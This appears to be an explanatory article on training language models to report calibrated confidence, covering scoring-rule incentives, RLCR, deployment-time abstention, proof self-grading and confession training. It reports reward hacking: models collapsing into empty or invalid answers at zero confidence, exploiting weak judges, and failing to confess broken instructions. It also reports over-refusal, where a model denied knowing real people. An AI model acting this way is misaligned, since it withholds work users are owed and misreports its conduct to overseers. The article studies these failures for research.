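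Adding a reward for correctness can remove this incentive. If a right answer earns an extra α, the average total with an honest report is

1 + (α − 1)·q + q²

| Accuracy | Brier score only | Correctness weighted by 1 | Correctness weighted by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

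The total changes with accuracy at a rate of α − 1 + 2q. Che and colleagues point out that this rate is positive at every level of accuracy only if α is greater than 1. If α is 0.5, the model would still gain by getting worse on any question it gets right less than 25% of the time.

At a weight of exactly 1, better answers never lower the model's reward, but the incentive to improve disappears as accuracy approaches zero. If the model reports zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 for correctness and 0 for the report, while a wrong answer earns 0 for correctness and 1 for the report. Both total 1, so a model that always reports zero confidence gains nothing by being right.

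This could matter on tasks such as code repair, where successes are rare at first. Suppose practice raises accuracy from 1% to 2%. Under an ordinary correctness reward, the improvement is worth 0.01. With honest reports, it is worth 0.0103 at a weight of 2, but only 0.0003 at a weight of 1.

For some other proper scores, no finite weight on correctness is large enough to stop a model from gaining by getting worse. The logarithmic score gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence, so its penalties are unbounded. With a weight of 1, a model with honest reports gains by getting worse whenever its accuracy is below 27%. A weight of 2 lowers that threshold to 12%, and larger weights lower it further but never to zero.

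### Training for accuracy and calibration together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rewards with a weight of 1 and calls the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyzes what might be wrong, and states a confidence between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so high confidence was justified on some questions and low confidence on others. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common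 sense.

In the table below, ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error | Ranking |
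|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy on HotpotQA but left the model reporting 90–100% confidence on almost every question. RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy, and its confidence reports were much better calibrated. On new tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than it was before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error. RLCR still left a large average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on these tasks, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

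The calibration error of 0.03 also makes the HotpotQA reports look more informative than they are. A model that reported 62% for every question would have a calibration error close to zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its average squared error, (Y − c)², would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's reports therefore carry information about individual answers, but most of the improvement over ordinary training, which had a squared error of 0.37, came from lowering confidence to a realistic level.

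Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 for RLCR and 0.26 for ordinary training, with accuracy of about 73% for both. On other kinds of question, RLCR was slightly less accurate than ordinary training (50.9% against 52.5%). After training on HotpotQA, it had been slightly more accurate, so it is unclear whether calibration training improves or harms accuracy on new tasks. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

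Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the ordinarily trained model the same instructions reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

### What happens without the correctness reward

Damani and colleagues also took the model from ordinary training and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Accuracy fell to 0%, while calibration error and squared error were both a perfect 0. A developer who monitored only calibration would have missed this degenerate no-op preference.

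In another run, they applied the Brier score only to the tokens of the analysis and the confidence report. Because the score no longer affected the reward for the answer's tokens, training did not encourage worse answers, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. SCoRe removes the incentive for a bad first answer in the same way, by rewarding each attempt separately. But the confidence reports were poor, since their ranking score was 0.53 and their squared error of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant report.

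The researchers suggest that training accuracy and calibration together helps both. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead finds that the two goals conflict, because in overconfident models the change that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most reduces calibration error. Its method computes separate advantages for the two goals.

The starting model may explain why separate credit did badly in the study by Damani and colleagues. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only learn from confidence values that the model samples. If a model reports 90–100% in every rollout, there is no report of 40% to reinforce. RLCR started from the base model, before ordinary training had narrowed the range of confidence it reported.

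The logarithmic score produced another collapse. In a toy task, the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of zero. Under the logarithmic score with a correctness weight of 1, an honest attempt scores higher than this no-op only if it is right at least 65% of the time, which is rare in this task. The trained model gave the invalid answer almost every time. A model trained with the Brier score made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not point out a no-op, the logarithmic version did not collapse, though it was slightly less accurate than RLCR.

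A developer should also check whether the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, because this can distort the model's confidence reports. Damani and colleagues only subtracted the group mean, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* includes the division in its description of typical confidence training. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and reports 0% confidence in half its rollouts and 10% in the other half. Both reports are off by five points, so their average scores are equal. But in groups of eight, 66% contain no right answer, and there a report of 0% scores 0.01 higher than a report of 10%. The division turns this difference into advantages of about +1 and −1. The other groups don't offset this, so training would push the reports towards zero even though the Brier score is proper.

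### Abstaining only at deployment

Che and colleagues also use the combined reward, with a weight of 2 on correctness, to train the confidence report in their remedy for refusal collapse. The remedy applies Chow's threshold (82% for a penalty of 4.5) only at deployment.

Training cannot teach the model to stop answering, because the model has no option to refuse. If the model reports a probability q of being correct and its true probability is c, the average Brier score changes with q at a rate of 2(q − c). If the model reports 0 on a question that it gets right 95% of the time, the rate is −1.9, so training pushes the report strongly back up. When the model can refuse, the corresponding push toward answering almost vanishes once it has stopped answering.

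This protection depends on a score that changes whenever the reported confidence changes. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the score constant for reports below the threshold. The scoring rule was still proper, but it had no gradient in that range. The learned confidence moved to the threshold, and the results were never better than with the full score.

In simulations with the full score, abstaining at deployment came close to the best possible coverage:

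| Model's signal about what it knows | Best possible coverage | Trained with a penalty | Trained to report confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

They then trained Qwen2.5 models on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had caused refusal collapse. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and average squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The initial 47% was measured on questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time, so the confidence signal was at first rejecting many correct answers. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05.

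Better answers alone would have lowered the squared error. At 69% accuracy, reporting a 69% chance of being correct on every question gives a squared error of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, the 1.5B model's reports scored no better than that constant, although the rise in coverage shows that they varied.

Che and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read the reported confidence from the model's hidden state after the question, instead of having the model state it in words. This is enough for a developer who runs the model and can attach such a probe, but it doesn't show that the model would write the same number if a user asked. Damani and colleagues did train written confidence, but with a correctness weight of 1 and no threshold for withholding answers, so neither study tested the whole recipe with written confidence.

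Damani and colleagues also trained a model that could abstain, giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's, but its calibration error was 0.31. Rewarding abstention teaches a model at most whether its chance of being right is above or below a single threshold.

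### What stated confidence measures

A threshold on a model's stated confidence is useful only if that confidence reflects its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight existing models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the next step. In that separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know".

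Stated confidence predicted the later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the ranking measure. For the probabilities the models assigned to their answer tokens, this difference was close to zero. In the four models that did not reason before answering, those probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, scoring 0.62–0.80 on the ranking measure compared with 0.51–0.68.

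A simple cutoff could explain part of this. If stated confidence is a rough estimate of correctness and the model withholds every answer below some confidence level, confidence will predict almost perfectly whether the model abstains, even though it predicts correctness only moderately. To test whether this was the full explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for, which should have left only noise. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (a median ranking of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

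This test assumes that token probabilities are a good measure of the evidence for an answer. That holds less well for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. But Kumaran also changed the internal activations of one model, Gemma 4, along a direction associated with stated confidence, which changed how often the model later abstained. Stated confidence seems to reflect a willingness to stand behind an answer, which depends only partly on whether the answer is right.

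Withholding answers according to an existing model's stated confidence may therefore do little more than reproduce the model's own choice to answer or abstain. Training with a proper scoring rule instead rewards confidence reports that predict correctness, and the rise in ranking score from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA suggests that a model can learn to produce them. Kumaran did not test models trained with RLCR. Repeating the two-step experiment on one would show whether its reports still contain a component that predicts whether the model will commit to an answer but not whether the answer is correct.

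### Agents and whether they will finish

For an agent, the correctness label can come from the outcome of the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used GRPO to reward an agent's stated confidence according to whether it eventually completed its task. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter agent's confidence was usable as an early warning of failure in ALFWorld's household tasks, and its success rate did not fall.

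The agent got better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A developer could use these predictions to pass hard tasks to a person before the agent wastes many turns on them, but not to choose the best of ten attempts. In TextWorld, a second text game, there was some sign that predictions early in an episode also distinguished between attempts. Results in a simulated online shop were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there.

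In the refund example, an agent could learn that disputes over lost parcels usually go wrong without learning to notice that it has just opened the wrong order. Noticing the wrong order would be more useful for deciding when to stop and check, but a task-level score may be too coarse to train this ability, because an agent can be well calibrated on average while reporting the same low probability for every attempt at a hard task.

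### Proofs, where another model supplies the truth

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write and grade a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained the model to grade its proofs as the verifier would.

The verifier was itself a language model. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even while reporting flaws that didn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses to check that the reported flaws existed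 and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier, without changing the accuracy of the scores.

The model that writes the proofs then earns

0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-grade) · (quality of the self-analysis)

where the accuracy of the self-grade is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. With a fully justified analysis, the rewards are:

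| Verifier's score | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets more reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, but it cannot gain by writing a bad proof and admitting the flaw, because correctness has more than three times the weight of the self-grade. The best policy is to find and fix flaws before submitting.

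The distance in this formula is the absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, the model does best by grading it 1. It therefore learns to give the most likely grade, so a proof it is 60% sure of gets the same grade as one it is 95% sure of. In the searches that used the most compute, Shao and colleagues got finer distinctions by averaging 64 analyses of each proof.

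After training, the model could improve its proofs by repeatedly grading and revising them. The proofs it graded highest out of 32 final proofs scored well above the average. The verifier also judged this comparison, so the scores would miss any flaw that both models overlook. Human experts marked the contest entries and gave the model full credit on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their marks support the system as a whole but do not measure the accuracy of its self-grades.

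As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, the system labelled these examples without people. It ran many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check any reported flaws. It gave a proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if none found a genuine flaw. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Retraining the verifier this way should make a model slower to learn to write persuasive but wrong proofs, but the labels now depend on models whose accuracy people only spot-check.

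### Writing, where only experts can judge

Stories and research plans can't be checked against an answer key or a strict standard of proof. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well models can be trained on such tasks with a limited number of expert judgments. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment research experiments. A copy of the model being trained graded the outputs, and a much stronger language model took the place of the human expert.

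When the untrained grader's judgment was the reward, the stories' expert scores rose at first and then fell. Even at the best checkpoint the researchers found, the story model, Qwen3-8B, had made only 8% of the improvement that direct training on expert scores produced. They then regularly collected the expert's written comments on the model's latest stories and fine-tuned the grader on them. This recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. Graders that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit.

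These experiments suggest that a developer could train the writer to grade its own work by scoring its self-grades against a grader that experts keep correcting, much as Shao and colleagues scored self-grades against a verifier. The experiments did not train the writer to grade itself.

Developers can sometimes choose questions for which they already know the right response. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher kalomaze asked Qwen3-8B about well-known people and about researchers who did not exist. A small scoring model rewarded informative answers about the first group and doubt about the second. In early runs, where the groups were unequal in size and the reward had no upper limit, the model began to deny knowing real people. After kalomaze balanced the groups and set the typical score of a good answer as the target, the model expressed doubt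 about invented people and still answered questions about real ones. Because kalomaze made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

### Rewarding a confession

A model may also need to report something other than a wrong answer, such as an instruction it broke or a shortcut it took to pass a test. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, the confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts.

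A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation and can't raise the main answer's reward by committing one in order to admit it. The same separation kept the answers intact when Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score only to the confidence report.

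The reward model judges the evidence in the confession, so the method does not require a label showing whether the model really broke an instruction. OpenAI argues that this works because a truthful account is usually easier to write than a false one that survives scrutiny. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, whose scores rose while their true quality fell. Its confessions became more accurate, however, and by the end they reported nearly all of its violations.

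That contrasts with the models that learned to persuade their own judges of wrong mathematical solutions. The difference may be that honesty is easier in a confession, because a model can admit a known shortcut in one sentence but may be unable to correct a wrong solution. If so, the method should work less well when the model doesn't know it has made a mistake, and OpenAI reports that most missed violations were of this kind.

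Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it did not confess must be higher, since it did not break an instruction in every case. If it broke one in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

A model that confessed to everything would reduce the 4.4% to zero, but its confessions would no longer depend on what it had done. This would be a no-op, like refusing every question. A developer should therefore also measure false confessions, on tasks where a program can check whether the model complied. One of OpenAI's examples is a letter whose sentences must alternate between 12 and 18 words. A word counter could check whether the letter follows that instruction, and the developer could use the result both to check the confessions and to correct the judge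 that rewards them.
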